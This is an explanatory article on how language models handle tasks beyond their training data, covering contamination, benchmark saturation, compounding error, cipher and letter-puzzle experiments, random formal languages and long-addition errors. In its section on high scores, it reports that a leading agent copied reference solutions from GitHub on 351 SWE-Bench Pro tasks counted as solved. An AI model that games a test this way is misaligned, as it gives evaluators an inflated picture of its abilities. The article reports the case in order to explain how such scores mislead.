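# How language models perform beyond familiar problems, and how reliable their code is there

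## What it means to go beyond the training data

Language models are computer programs that learn to continue text by training on very large collections of it. Companies sell them as assistants for writing, mathematics and programming, and their performance varies greatly from task to task. Some programming tests use agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools such as a file editor and a program runner. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, October 2026) reported that the best agent tested resolved 99.4% of 642 repair tasks from real software projects. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, May 2026) gave agents a finished program and its documentation and asked them to write new code that behaves the same way, which is a larger job. The best published rate of complete success on that test is about one in five.

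Those two numbers come from different tests and different models, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. It also depends on which programs the testers pick. On MirrorCode, another rebuilding test, the leading model reached 56% in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Still, both tasks are programming, and models that nearly always succeed at one often fail at the other. Rebuilding may be harder because it is less like the models' training data, or simply because a larger task leaves more room for error. Telling these explanations apart requires some understanding of how the models learn.

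### How a language model learns

Training begins with a large set of numbers, called parameters, at random values. The model receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the word that did come next more probable after that passage. After "I wrote a", a trained model should rate "book" as likely and "waffle" as unlikely. To produce text, the model picks a word according to its probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats the process.

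A model learns more than phrasing from this procedure. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Embers of autoregression* that a text containing "17 + 34 =" gives practice in arithmetic, and one containing "In summary" gives practice in summarizing. The tasks a model practices depend on its training distribution, which is the range of examples it learned from and how often each kind occurred. A task can be in that distribution but so rare that the model learns it badly.

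When GPT-4 was the leading model, McCoy and colleagues argued that a model should be more accurate when a task is common and when its answer is common, even if frequency has no bearing on what is correct. They reasoned from Bayes' rule, by which the most probable output for a given input is the one that maximizes P(input | output) × P(output). When a model decodes a cipher, only one output fits the input, so the first factor should determine the answer. But the model estimates that factor imprecisely, so several outputs remain plausible, and the second factor, how likely the text is in general, biases the model towards familiar sentences.

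Researchers tested GPT-4 on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. Internet forums conventionally use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and it appears over 100 times more often in web text than a shift of 12, which is no harder to decode. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages at the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and under 3% at every other shift. At a shift of 13, it was right 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. For one message with a shift of 10, GPT-4 answered with the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

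Those percentages are historical and shouldn't be read as describing a current model. McCoy and colleagues also used the plainest prompts available, since they were claiming only that some things are harder for models than others. But the pattern persisted after GPT-4. A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), tested o1, an OpenAI model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, on the ciphers. Accuracy still ranged from 47% on the least likely messages to 92% on the most likely, and o1 wrote more before answering the unlikely ones. Newer models have moved further from pure next-word prediction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists reinforcement learning alongside next-word prediction as a main ingredient. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, so the training distribution includes those tasks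 as well as the text.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

A straight line through a child's height at ages four, six, eight and ten gives a good estimate for age seven. Extended to age thirty, it gives a height of more than two and a half metres. The first estimate is interpolation, which falls between known cases, and the second is extrapolation, which goes beyond them. People often say that neural networks, which include language models, interpolate well and extrapolate badly.

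The distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is clear with one variable but harder to draw with thousands. One textbook definition counts a new case as interpolation if it falls inside the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest region that contains all of them and every straight line between any two points in it. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that once the data have more than about 100 dimensions, new cases almost never fall inside. A case can be slightly unusual in so many directions that nearly every case is unusual in at least one. By that definition, a network that correctly labels an ordinary photograph of a cat is extrapolating, so the definition doesn't separate easy cases from hard ones.

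Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied by examining the network's last internal layer, which holds a condensed form of the input. Most test cases did lie inside the convex hull of the training examples there. But being inside the hull was a poor predictor of whether the network was right, and closeness to training examples was a better one.

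Neither study concerned language models, but the idea of closeness also applies to them, though two texts can have similar wording and still pose very different problems. Swapping the names in a word problem doesn't change the answer, but swapping "before" for "after" may reverse it. For the cases ahead, a task is therefore out of distribution if it is rare in or absent from the training data, or if it differs from the examples there in a way that affects the answer. Extrapolation means getting such tasks right.

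A task can leave familiar ground in four ways:

- The input gets longer, as when a model that has met mostly short sums must add two sixty-digit numbers.
- One detail changes, as when someone rewords a famous riddle so that the famous answer is wrong.
- The rules or the language change, as when a beginner's programming exercise calls for a language that few people use.
- The whole gets larger, as when the job is to write a complete program instead of mending one fault in it.

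Models may fail for different reasons in each case. A longer sum uses a rule the model has already learned, only more times. An altered riddle is hard because a very common answer is close to the right one. McCoy and colleagues showed this on a small scale by changing one word in ordinary sentences before putting them into cipher. When the hidden message said that names "were chanted for security reasons", GPT-4 returned "changed", and both GPT models gave the likelier sentence more often than the real one. A cipher with a shift of 12 involves new rules. In a large program, every part may be familiar but the combination new. Real tasks mix these difficulties. For example, a large program in a rare language can be unfamiliar in both its language and its combination of parts.

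### Why outsiders can seldom tell

Companies seldom publish what they train their commercial models on, so outsiders have to use a proxy to judge whether a task is out of distribution for one of these models.

The oldest test of whether a task goes beyond the training data is how rare it is on the public web. McCoy and colleagues counted cipher shifts in C4, a public collection of web text, and variants of Pig Latin in another called the Pile. They also invented a variant, "Boar Etruscan", which adds -uv to words where Pig Latin adds -ay. Such counts are reasonable evidence about a model that learned mostly from the web. They are weaker evidence about a model also trained on tasks its developer wrote or generated, because that training may have covered a language extensively even if few public pages do.

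Testers can also use problems newer than the model. Scale AI's *Coding* says LiveCodeBench takes its puzzles from recent programming competitions for this reason, and Dan and colleagues mention two collections, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, that keep adding new repair tasks. These problems stop being new once someone trains a model on later text. Recent problems may also be unoriginal, since competition setters reuse ideas. Testers can also use code that was never public. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro (Private Dataset)* draws on the proprietary code of start-up companies, which is unlikely to appear word for word in a model's training data.

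A program can also generate the problems at random. There are about 10^40 pairs of twenty-digit numbers, so a random pair is almost certainly absent from any training set. This is the strongest of these guarantees, but it covers only the particular sum. The model may have been trained on millions of other twenty-digit additions, and a tester outside the company could not find out whether it had.

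### What a high score can mean

A model that scores 98% on a test may have a general method that would work equally well on other problems of the same kind. It may instead be recalling answers it has already seen, or the test may accept wrong answers.

A model can recall answers to a test if its training data contains the questions or their solutions, a problem called contamination. Tests built from public software are exposed to it because the fix for each old fault is usually public too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of repair tasks, as increasingly contaminated. An agent with internet access can also look up the answers. During the overhaul of SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the reference solution word for word from the code-hosting site GitHub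 on 351 tasks counted as solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, or about two-thirds. Copying had inflated the score, but the model could do most of these tasks without it, so a contaminated score is better read as uninformative than as proof of inability.

The harm from weak tests is harder to notice. One task that Dan and colleagues threw out was to add a cache (a store of recent results) to a program, but the tests checked only what happened when something went wrong. A cache that never saved or found anything would have passed. Tests can also reject good work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions asked for one space where the hidden test required two.

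One way to separate method from recall is to use a perturbed test, a known test whose questions have been altered in a controlled way. If the numbers in a problem are changed, a general method should still work, but a memorized answer should be wrong. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) classify performance that looks adequate but fails under small changes as a failure of robustness, separate from plain inability.

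High scores also bring the problem of saturation. A benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), now one of the company's archived benchmarks, listed the top three models at 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2% on 1 September 2026. Saturation can happen quickly. On SWE-Bench Pro, the intended successor, OpenAI reports that leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even when one test is saturated, related tests may still separate the models. In ARC Prize's published results for its series of abstract puzzles, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic tie at 98.5% on the first edition, and a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scores 96.5%. On the third edition, the leaders score between 97% and 100%, while Inkling 2 Small scores 2.55%.

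### Many steps and many attempts

Length alone can turn a small error rate into a large one. If a task takes n steps, each step goes wrong with probability e, and the errors are independent of one another, then the chance that every step succeeds is

(1 − e)^n

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
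| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Across each row of the table, the chance of a fully correct result falls as steps accumulate, which is called compounding error. Down each column, the chance rises as the error rate falls. The number of steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect run drops to one half is roughly 0.69/e, where e is the error rate per step, so cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises that number from about 69 to about 690. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) emphasizes that an accuracy gain that looks negligible on short questions, from 99% to 99.9%, can let a model complete tasks ten times as long.

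The formula is a baseline, and real models depart from it in both directions. Experiments in the same paper found that accuracy per step changes over a long task, and that models sometimes correct their own mistakes, which the formula leaves out. A survey of long-running agents, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), concludes that independent errors are a useful null model but not a confirmed law. It finds instead that some runs go fine and others derail badly, for reasons researchers cannot yet predict.

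Average accuracy therefore needs to be kept separate from reliability. Two systems could both average 90% on a hundred tasks, one by solving the same ninety every time and the other by having an independent 90% chance of solving each task on each attempt. Over three attempts, the first system would solve the same ninety tasks every time. The second would solve nearly all hundred at least once, a measure called pass@3, but only about 73 of them all three times, a measure called pass^3. Pass@3 matters to a user who can check the results and try again, while pass^3 matters to a user who has to trust a single run.

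Average scores also don't show which tasks a model can solve. In July 2026, three models tied for first on a software benchmark run by Snorkel AI (2026), each solving 33 tasks to the required standard. Only 13 tasks were solved by all three models, and 55 were solved by at least one.

Both ideas apply to large software. In *ViBench 2.0*, Catasta (2026) had models build 17 web products through a long series of feature requests, then checked them against 544 test plans, an average of 32 per product. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans, but at most 65% of their builds passed every one. With a 2% error rate and 32 independent plans, the formula predicts 52%. The actual figure may be higher because faults cluster in the same builds, or because the products differ in size.

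## Experiments with tasks the models cannot have seen

Researchers who train their own models know exactly what the training data contains, and they can test other people's models on randomly generated problems. The results of these experiments look contradictory at first. Some models fail when a four-letter string gains a fifth letter, while another learned to multiply numbers of up to ten digits and then correctly multiplied numbers of a thousand digits.

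### Small models and letter puzzles

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained language models from scratch on a single kind of puzzle. Each puzzle gives a string of letters and a list of operations to apply in order. Operation F1 shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL, F1 and F2, a model should write the intermediate string NCCY and then the answer, CCYN. Researchers call written intermediate steps like NCCY a chain of thought. The training data contained no English and no other puzzles, so the team knew which combinations and lengths each model had seen.

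They counted a response as correct only if both the intermediate step and the answer were right.

| What changed | Training puzzles | Test puzzles | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One pair of operations | The same pair | 100% |
| New pair, known operations | Three of the four possible pairs | The fourth pair | 0.01% |
| One new operation | F1 twice | F1, then F2 | 0% |
| Only new operations | F1 twice | F2 twice | 0% |
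| Length of the string | Four letters | Two, three, five or six letters | 0% |

The rows with new operations are weak evidence. F2 is an arbitrary label, so neither a model nor a person could infer its meaning from examples of F1 alone. The new pair is a fairer test because the training puzzles included each operation in both first and second place.

The wrong answers followed a pattern. One model, trained only on F1 followed by F2, received HUSP with the instruction to apply F1 twice. It correctly wrote UHFC, then applied F2 anyway and answered HFCU. The right answer was HUSP, since shifting a letter by 13 twice returns the original letter. In the new-pair test, the intermediate string was always right, but the final answer almost never was. Even the 0.01% that were right look like coincidence, because F1 and F2 give the same result for some strings, such as ANAN. Of the 456,976 possible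 four-letter strings, 26 have this property, or about 0.006%.

The opposite mismatch also occurred when models trained on F1 then F2 were tested on F2 then F1. They got every answer right and every intermediate step wrong. They wrote out the steps in the order they had been trained on, but the order of these two operations does not affect the answer. Zhao and colleagues then added a third operation, which reverses the string. Order does matter when this operation is combined with F2, and models trained on one order of that pair got 0% on the other for both steps and answers. So in this setting one could not reliably infer a correct method from a correct answer, or a correct answer from a correct first step.

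Models failed in a similar way on strings of new lengths. A model trained on four-letter strings was given IGLLQ and answered TYYV instead of TYYDV. Nothing in its training data showed that length could vary. Models did better on new lengths when the experimenters split the training text differently, so that it covered a range of effective lengths.

The failures were also easy to repair one at a time. Models generally learned the missing operations quickly after further training in which about 0.015% of the examples used them. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch, because it slightly expands the training distribution and leaves the model just as limited outside it.

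### Do small models say anything about large ones?

Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objected that these experiments show very little. The model had roughly 600,000 parameters, and Goedecke doubts that a model that small can reason at all. The letter puzzles also involve following a fixed procedure, whereas real reasoning models try an approach and switch to another when it isn't working. People also do badly outside their own field, so a model's failure out of distribution doesn't show that its reasoning is fake.

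The current version of the study partly addresses the point about size. It covers models trained from scratch with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and the larger ones failed in the same way. The researchers also took two existing models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and trained them further on the puzzles. Both reached 100% on familiar puzzles, but on new pairs of known operations LLaMA3-8B scored 8.5% and Qwen3-14B 0.01%. Disturbing the format with random insertions, deletions and replacements at a rate of 5% reduced accuracy from 100% to 32% for LLaMA3-8B and to 10% for Qwen3-14B.

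This is better evidence than the small models alone, but the extra training was so narrow that it may itself have made a flexible model rigid. It ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples, or about three million examples counting repeats, all in one rigid format. People also use these systems very differently. A user would explain in plain words what F1 and F2 do, and this experiment didn't test whether a large model could then apply F2 twice.

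Goedecke's complaint about recipes is correct, but it limits the conclusion more than it refutes it. Much useful work, including long arithmetic, consists of following a recipe for longer than usual. The comparison with people is harder to judge without human results. A person who could apply F2 before or after F1 could probably also apply it twice, but they would have years of other experience to draw on, which the small models lacked.

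Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem, which in simplified form reads:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as the training set grows

Here B is the largest possible error on a single question, and Δ measures how far the test questions differ from the training questions, from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). The theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, so the error need not rise as Δ rises. Once Δ reaches one half, the bound is no longer informative, because the error can never exceed B anyway. A model with a general method could therefore make no mistakes even when the test and training questions don't overlap.

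### From ten digits to a thousand

In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) trained several small models to multiply a number of up to 10 digits by a number of one or two digits, then tested them on longer numbers. The best model, Mamba, scored 100% when the longer number had 1,000 digits, the largest size tried. It did the same for addition after training on numbers of at most five digits. An answer counted as correct only if every step of the working also matched the correct procedure.

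Mamba is a state space model, a network that reads text in order and keeps a memory of fixed size. Malach and colleagues first proved that no such model can do this task alone. When the model begins its answer, its memory can be in only a limited number of states, and each state leads to one answer (leaving aside randomness). The number of possible answers grows with every digit, so past some length there are more answers than states. Writing out intermediate steps first doesn't help, because those steps still have to pass through the same memory.

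The tool removes this limit by giving the model a set of pointers into the text. The model can issue commands to move a pointer one place left or right and read the character there. It adds its working to the text, so it can move the pointers back there later. The tool does no arithmetic, so the model multiplies by moving a pointer to the last digit of each number, reading both digits, multiplying them, adding the carry, writing down the result and moving on. When it has a row of results for each digit of the second number, it adds the rows in the same way.

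The length of the number matters much less under this arrangement. At each step, the model needs only the digits in front of it, the carry and its current stage in the procedure. Short multiplications cover nearly all of the limited number of such situations, so almost every step of a 1,000-digit problem is familiar even though the whole problem is new. The steps still have to be extremely accurate. Multiplying a 1,000-digit number by a two-digit one takes about 2,000 single-digit multiplications, not counting the pointer movements. If errors were independent, an error rate of just 0.035% per multiplication would make half of the attempts fail.

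Variations on the addition experiment show how much the model's success depended on this particular tool. In one, the model had a calculator and only had to send it the two numbers in a single command. It was perfect on five-digit sums but could hardly handle longer ones, presumably because it still had to copy out both numbers itself. In another, the model wrote the same working but had to produce what the pointers would have read itself, and it did poorly even on short sums.

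Mamba learned to carry out an algorithm that people had supplied, since its training examples spelled out the school method step by step. Its success also depended on the type of model. Mamba keeps a fixed-size memory, while Transformers, the type behind most commercial language models, can look back over the whole preceding text. Pythia, a small Transformer with the same training and the same tool, scored 79% when multiplying a 20-digit number by a one-digit number and close to zero on larger problems. On a more realistic task, fixing an artificial bug spread across many files, Transformers did better within the range of sizes seen in training, but Mamba held up better on larger projects, provided its training examples showed the work being done a few files at a time.

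Together, the two studies suggest that the form of the training examples matters a great deal. The letter-puzzle models were trained on whole puzzles of one fixed shape, while Mamba was trained on small steps, using numbers of many lengths, and had a reliable way to find its position.

### Languages drawn at random

Large commercial models have been trained on a far broader range of material than either of these, so the way to give them an unfamiliar task is to generate one at random. Formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, are a convenient source of such tasks.

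A finite-state machine can define a language. It reads a string one symbol at a time and stores only which of a few states it is in. A machine for "strings with an even number of a's" needs two states, *even* and *odd*. It starts in *even*, switches whenever it reads an a, ignores every other letter, and accepts the string if it ends in *even*. A three-state machine could track the remainder when a count is divided by three.

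*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) tests whether language models can learn the patterns of randomly generated three-state machines from examples. These machines define only 78,786 languages, so a model may have seen some of them in training, but choosing at random avoids favouring the well-known ones.

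In the first task, the model saw 30 accepted strings of ten letters and had to complete a new string so that the machine would accept it. In the second, each letter came with a 1 if the machine would accept the string up to that point and a 0 if not, and the model had to supply the last label. For the even-a's machine, such a sequence might run:

a0 b0 c0 a1 b1 c1 a0 a1 b1 b1 c1 c1 a0 a?

The answer is 1, because the final a is the sixth. An n-gram counter, a much cruder method, also predicts 1, without distinguishing even from odd. It takes the last few characters, finds where they occurred earlier and predicts whatever followed them most often. Here the last four characters are "1a0a", which appeared once before, followed by a 1.

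| Method | Completing a string | Supplying the last label |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every three-state machine | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| Counting with 6-grams | 91.7% | 93.5% |
| Counting with 4-grams | 89.6% | 91.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.8% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 77.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 73.5% | 88.7% |
| Baseline without pattern matching | 53.3% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5, with the structure explained | 87.5% | 96.6% |

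All the language models did worse than 4-gram counting when given only the examples. Their type of network can solve such problems, though. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work in which Transformers trained specifically on such machines, with four to twelve states, learned new ones from examples better than n-gram counters did. More capable models did not always do better. Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model that simply predicted the next character, beat GPT-5 at supplying the label.

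For the test in the bottom row of the table, the researchers described the machine as a house of three rooms with red or green walls, in which each letter is a portal to a fixed room. GPT-5 then matched the exhaustive search on labels and clearly beat the counters, so its difficulty on that task lay mostly in working out what kind of problem it was. Completing strings remained harder, and GPT-5's score there depended on the wording of the hint. It scored 87.5% with the room description, still slightly below 4-gram counting, and 66% when told outright that the language came from a three-state machine. GPT-5's figures come from only 30 machines and have a margin of error of several points.

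### Long grammars and shorter reasoning

*RELIC* removes the guesswork by giving the model all the rules. They take the form of a grammar, which is a list of permitted replacements. A tiny one might be:

- S → X Y
- X → P Q
- P → the, Q → dog, Y → barks

Starting from S and replacing symbols until none can be replaced gives "the dog barks". This grammar generates no other string, so "dog the barks" is outside the language. The grammars in *RELIC* work the same way but use meaningless codes in place of words. Larger grammars have several replacements for the same symbol, so deciding whether they generate a given string requires searching through the alternatives.

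*RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether models could recognize strings that a given grammar can produce. It used 200 random grammars, the largest with several hundred rules, and strings of up to 50 symbols. There are so many possible pairs of grammar and string that a model has almost certainly never seen the one it is given. Each question had a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's o3 did best with 70.4%, followed by GPT-4.1-mini at 63.4% and o4-mini at 59.2%, while three small open models scored about 48%. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings. Accuracy began to drop sharply somewhere between 5 and 15 symbols, and on the largest grammars every model was close to guessing. On 50-symbol strings, GPT-4.1-mini answered yes to nearly everything.

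The amount the models wrote before answering is more revealing than their scores. The standard algorithm for this problem takes time proportional to G × ℓ³, where G is the number of rules and ℓ the length of the string, so going from 10 symbols to 50 multiplies the work by 125. A language model may need fewer steps, but even the lowest theoretical estimate from Petty and colleagues, in which the work grows as ℓ to the power 1.7, implies about 15 times as many for the longer string. But the number of reasoning tokens (the words and word fragments a model writes before its answer) peaked early, at around a tenth of the permitted maximum, and then fell as the strings got longer. Other researchers have reported the same decline as puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi get harder.

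The GPT-4.1 models show their reasoning, so the researchers had GPT-5 sort their responses into those that tried to apply the rules and those that guessed from a loose feature such as the string's length. Guessing became the main approach at about the same point as the token counts began to fall. One model rejected a string for lacking a symbol that wasn't in the grammar. OpenAI doesn't release the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, so their switch to guessing is an inference from the token counts.

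The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. The theoretical requirement concerns the hardest cases, and a short argument is sometimes enough to reject a string, for instance if it contains two symbols that can never occur next to each other. But if the models had been finding such shortcuts, their accuracy should have stayed high, and it didn't. The strings outside the language were also easy ones, made of randomly picked symbols. The researchers' software can produce harder ones by slightly altering valid strings.

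Extra training had no significant effect on the two small Gemma models tested. In the letter puzzles, by contrast, a few examples fixed each failure. One possible reason for the difference is that the Gemma models were trained only on grammars, strings and correct answers, without the intermediate steps.

### What carries over to current models

The letter puzzles show that a network can score 100% on familiar problems without having a method that works on any others. In the multiplication experiment, another network also scored 100%, but its method worked on problems a hundredfold beyond its training range. A test drawn only from the training range can't distinguish the two kinds of network.

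These experiments don't give a failure rate for the models on sale in December 2026. The most recent commercial model tested was GPT-5, from August 2025, and *RELIC* used models available in April and May of that year. Petty and colleagues found that models with higher scores on general tests of reasoning and instruction-following tended to handle longer strings. Newer models should therefore do better, but the correlation doesn't show by how much.

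The random-language tests also measured what models can do in text alone. A model that can write and run programs could use a standard textbook algorithm to check a string against a grammar instead of searching by hand. The result would then depend on whether the model recognized the problem and wrote the program correctly. GPT-5 improved when someone explained the structure, which suggests that recognizing the problem may be an obstacle, at least when the examples come without a description.

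A good score from a current model would also be hard to interpret, because developers can generate grammars and finite-state machines as easily as researchers can and may already train on them.

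## Adding long numbers

The school method for adding two numbers is the same at every length. You write one number under the other, add each column from the right, and carry a one whenever a column reaches ten. A patient person who can do this with four digits can do it with forty, so long sums are a good test of whether a model has a general method. The small Mamba network passed such a test at 1,000 digits, but it had a pointer tool and training examples that showed each step, and commercial models often have to answer without either.

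### Accuracy from 1 to 100 digits

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of commercial models. The Google team drew 100 random pairs of numbers of each length from 1 to 100 digits, which made 10,000 sums. The prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, and also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with permission to run code. They marked leniently, ignoring commas and accepting any reply that contained the right number.

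Every model that had to answer without code fell well below 100% accuracy. Most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits, and mistakes were especially common beyond 50. Larger models were generally more accurate. Some models, though, did better on certain longer numbers than on slightly shorter ones.

Most mistakes were of two types. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one were shifted sideways. In a close-carry error, it gets a borderline carry wrong.

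| Model | Mistakes of these two types | More common type |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Close carry |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Misalignment |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | Misalignment |

For the other three models, the share was between 55.6% and 77.5%. These are shares of each model's own mistakes, so they don't show which models made fewer mistakes. Some of the remaining mistakes were answers at least 1.5 times as long as the correct one, sometimes thousands of digits long.

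### Numbers that slip sideways

The correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011. If the second number slips one place to the right, the sum becomes a different one:

```
  correct         slipped one place
   555555           555555
 + 123456         +  123456
 --------         ---------
   679011           5679006
```

The slipped sum is correct for the misaligned numbers, but it is about eight times too large for the original ones. Bie and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a misalignment if its first six digits matched those of the sum produced by a slip of up to ten places in either direction. A random answer would pass that check about 0.002% of the time, so few of these matches can be coincidence.

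The size of the typical slip suggests that it is related to how models split numbers into tokens, the units in which they read and write text. GPT-5 and GPT-4o split a long number into three-digit tokens from the left and put any leftover digits in a shorter token at the end, so a 13-digit number becomes four full tokens and a single digit. Token counts suggest that Claude Opus 4.1 does much the same, while the Gemini and Gemma models appear to read each digit separately. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often slipped by three places and the Gemini and Gemma models by one, which is the width of one token in each case.

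GPT-5's accuracy also varied in a cycle of three digits. It was significantly higher when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which leaves no short token at the end. The misalignment rates of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 followed the same cycle, but those of the models that tokenize each digit separately did not.

The models that read single digits made more misalignment errors overall, so three-digit tokens alone don't explain the errors. Bie and colleagues suggest that long tokens may help a model keep its place, and that mixing long and short tokens removes part of that benefit. The evidence supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because it is a correlation across a handful of models that differ in many other ways.

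### Carries that are nearly a tie

A language model writes its answer from left to right, so it must produce the first digit before it has written any of the columns that determine that digit. People avoid this problem by adding from right to left, so they know each carry before they need it.

In the sum 473 + 226 = 699, the hundreds digits add up to 6 and the tens digits add up to 9, just short of a carry. If the first number were 474, the units would add up to 10 and carry 1 into the tens, which would then carry 1 into the hundreds, giving 700. The first digit of the answer therefore depends on the units digits. A model that wrongly carries 1 into the hundreds in the original sum would answer 799, and one that misses that carry in the altered sum would answer 600.

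In most columns, it is easier to tell whether to carry. A total of 4 is far too small to produce a carry, and a total of 16 produces one whatever happens in the columns to its right. The close cases are totals of 9 and 10, including any carry that came in. Bie and colleagues found that the leftmost wrong digit was far more often next to one of these columns than to any other kind, and that it was off by one in the direction a mistaken carry would produce.

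Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, looked for the cause inside a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, as it added three 10-digit numbers. For each position, they calculated how much the columns to its right contribute, in units of that position. For the hundreds digit, the contribution is 0.99 in 473 + 226 and 1.00 in 474 + 226. The true carry is this value rounded down, so it is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The model's internal state varied smoothly with the value. Wen and colleagues propose that the model holds a slightly noisy estimate of the value and then rounds it, and their theory correctly predicted that errors would cluster where the value is near a whole number. When two numbers are added, the value lies between 0.9 and 1.1 exactly when the column total is 9 or 10.

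Even when the model wrote the wrong digit, its internal state often contained the information needed for the right one. Wen and colleagues trained simple classifiers that could recover the correct digit from that state, and a consistency check built on these classifiers repaired many of the errors.

When two random numbers are added, about 19% of columns have a close carry, meaning a total of 9 or 10. Two random digits add up to 9 in 10% of cases, to 8 in 9% and to 10 in 9%, and a carry comes in about half the time, so totals of 9 and 10 each occur in about 9.5% of columns. Suppose a model gets 2% of close carries wrong and makes no other mistakes. A 50-digit sum has about 9.5 close carries, so the model would get it right about 83% of the time (0.98^9.5). For a 100-digit sum, the figure is about 68%.

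This calculation uses the compounding-error formula, which assumes that carry mistakes are independent. To test that assumption, Bie and colleagues selected sums, typically about 75 digits long, with exactly 15 close carries, and counted how many of those carries each model got right before its first carry error. The counts were close to what independent errors would produce, especially for Gemma 3 27B, although several models were more reliable on the last close carry than the formula predicts.

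Another experiment seems to contradict this. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave models repetitive tasks without tools, and tested Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet on addition. In all 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then collapsed faster than a constant error rate per step would allow. Both findings can be true, because a model could make independent mistakes at a rate that is higher in longer sums. Bie and colleagues examined how errors are distributed within sums that have the same number of close carries, while Hou and colleagues examined how accuracy changes as problems grow. Hou and colleagues also put ten problems in each prompt, which made the replies longer and may have steepened the fall.

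### What random sums leave out

Random numbers rarely contain a long run of columns that each add up to 9, the pattern that makes a carry travel furthest. A model could therefore score 100% on random sums and still lack a fully general method. An experiment from November 2026 produced examples of this.

In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) started from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that gets almost no sums right from 17 digits on. After further training on sums of up to 12 digits, the model got 91.5% right within that range, but only 13.0% at 13 to 20 digits and none at 21 to 30. Rivadeneira Quintero also had an AI coding agent design the missing parts of the network and write their numerical values directly, without training. The agent could run the model only on sums of up to 12 digits, but all ten of its attempts, half of them on an even smaller model, scored 100% at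 every length up to 30 digits.

According to the agent's own reports, however, the new parts can fail when five to eight consecutive columns, depending on the attempt, each add up to 9. Only about one in 4,000 random sums of 30-digit numbers has at least five such columns in a row, so a test with 100 sums at each length would probably miss the fault. Anyone could trigger it on purpose with 555555 + 444445.

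### Multiplication goes wrong differently

Long multiplication consists of many small multiplications followed by an addition, so it might produce the same carry errors. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) looked for these errors in five small models, using 16,991 problems from one digit times one digit to three digits times four. The models had to answer immediately. The best scored 60.8%, and Qwen3.5-2B, which the researchers studied most closely, scored 56.4%.

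Errors didn't cluster around close carries. The rounding theory of Wen and colleagues, fitted to Qwen3.5-2B's results, predicted the error rate less well than a flat line. One reason may be that carries are larger and more varied in multiplication than in addition. When two numbers are added, a carry is never more than 1, but the tens column of 99 × 99 produces a carry of 17.

When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, however, the wrong digit still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, against about 44% expected by chance. If the right answer were 6,132, a mistake such as 6,152 would be far more typical than 6,142. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself, but they didn't examine the model's internal state to check. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, most wrong digits were instead off by one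 (64% and 85%, respectively).

This odd-even pattern varies between models. It was weaker in two other Qwen models, at just under 70%, and absent from a Llama and a Gemma model, though those two were so inaccurate that any pattern would be hard to see. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that when a small network was trained only to multiply four-digit numbers, its errors were almost always off by one. The network reached 89% accuracy when spaces separated the digits and 1% when they didn't, so how a model receives digits can matter even more in multiplication than in addition.

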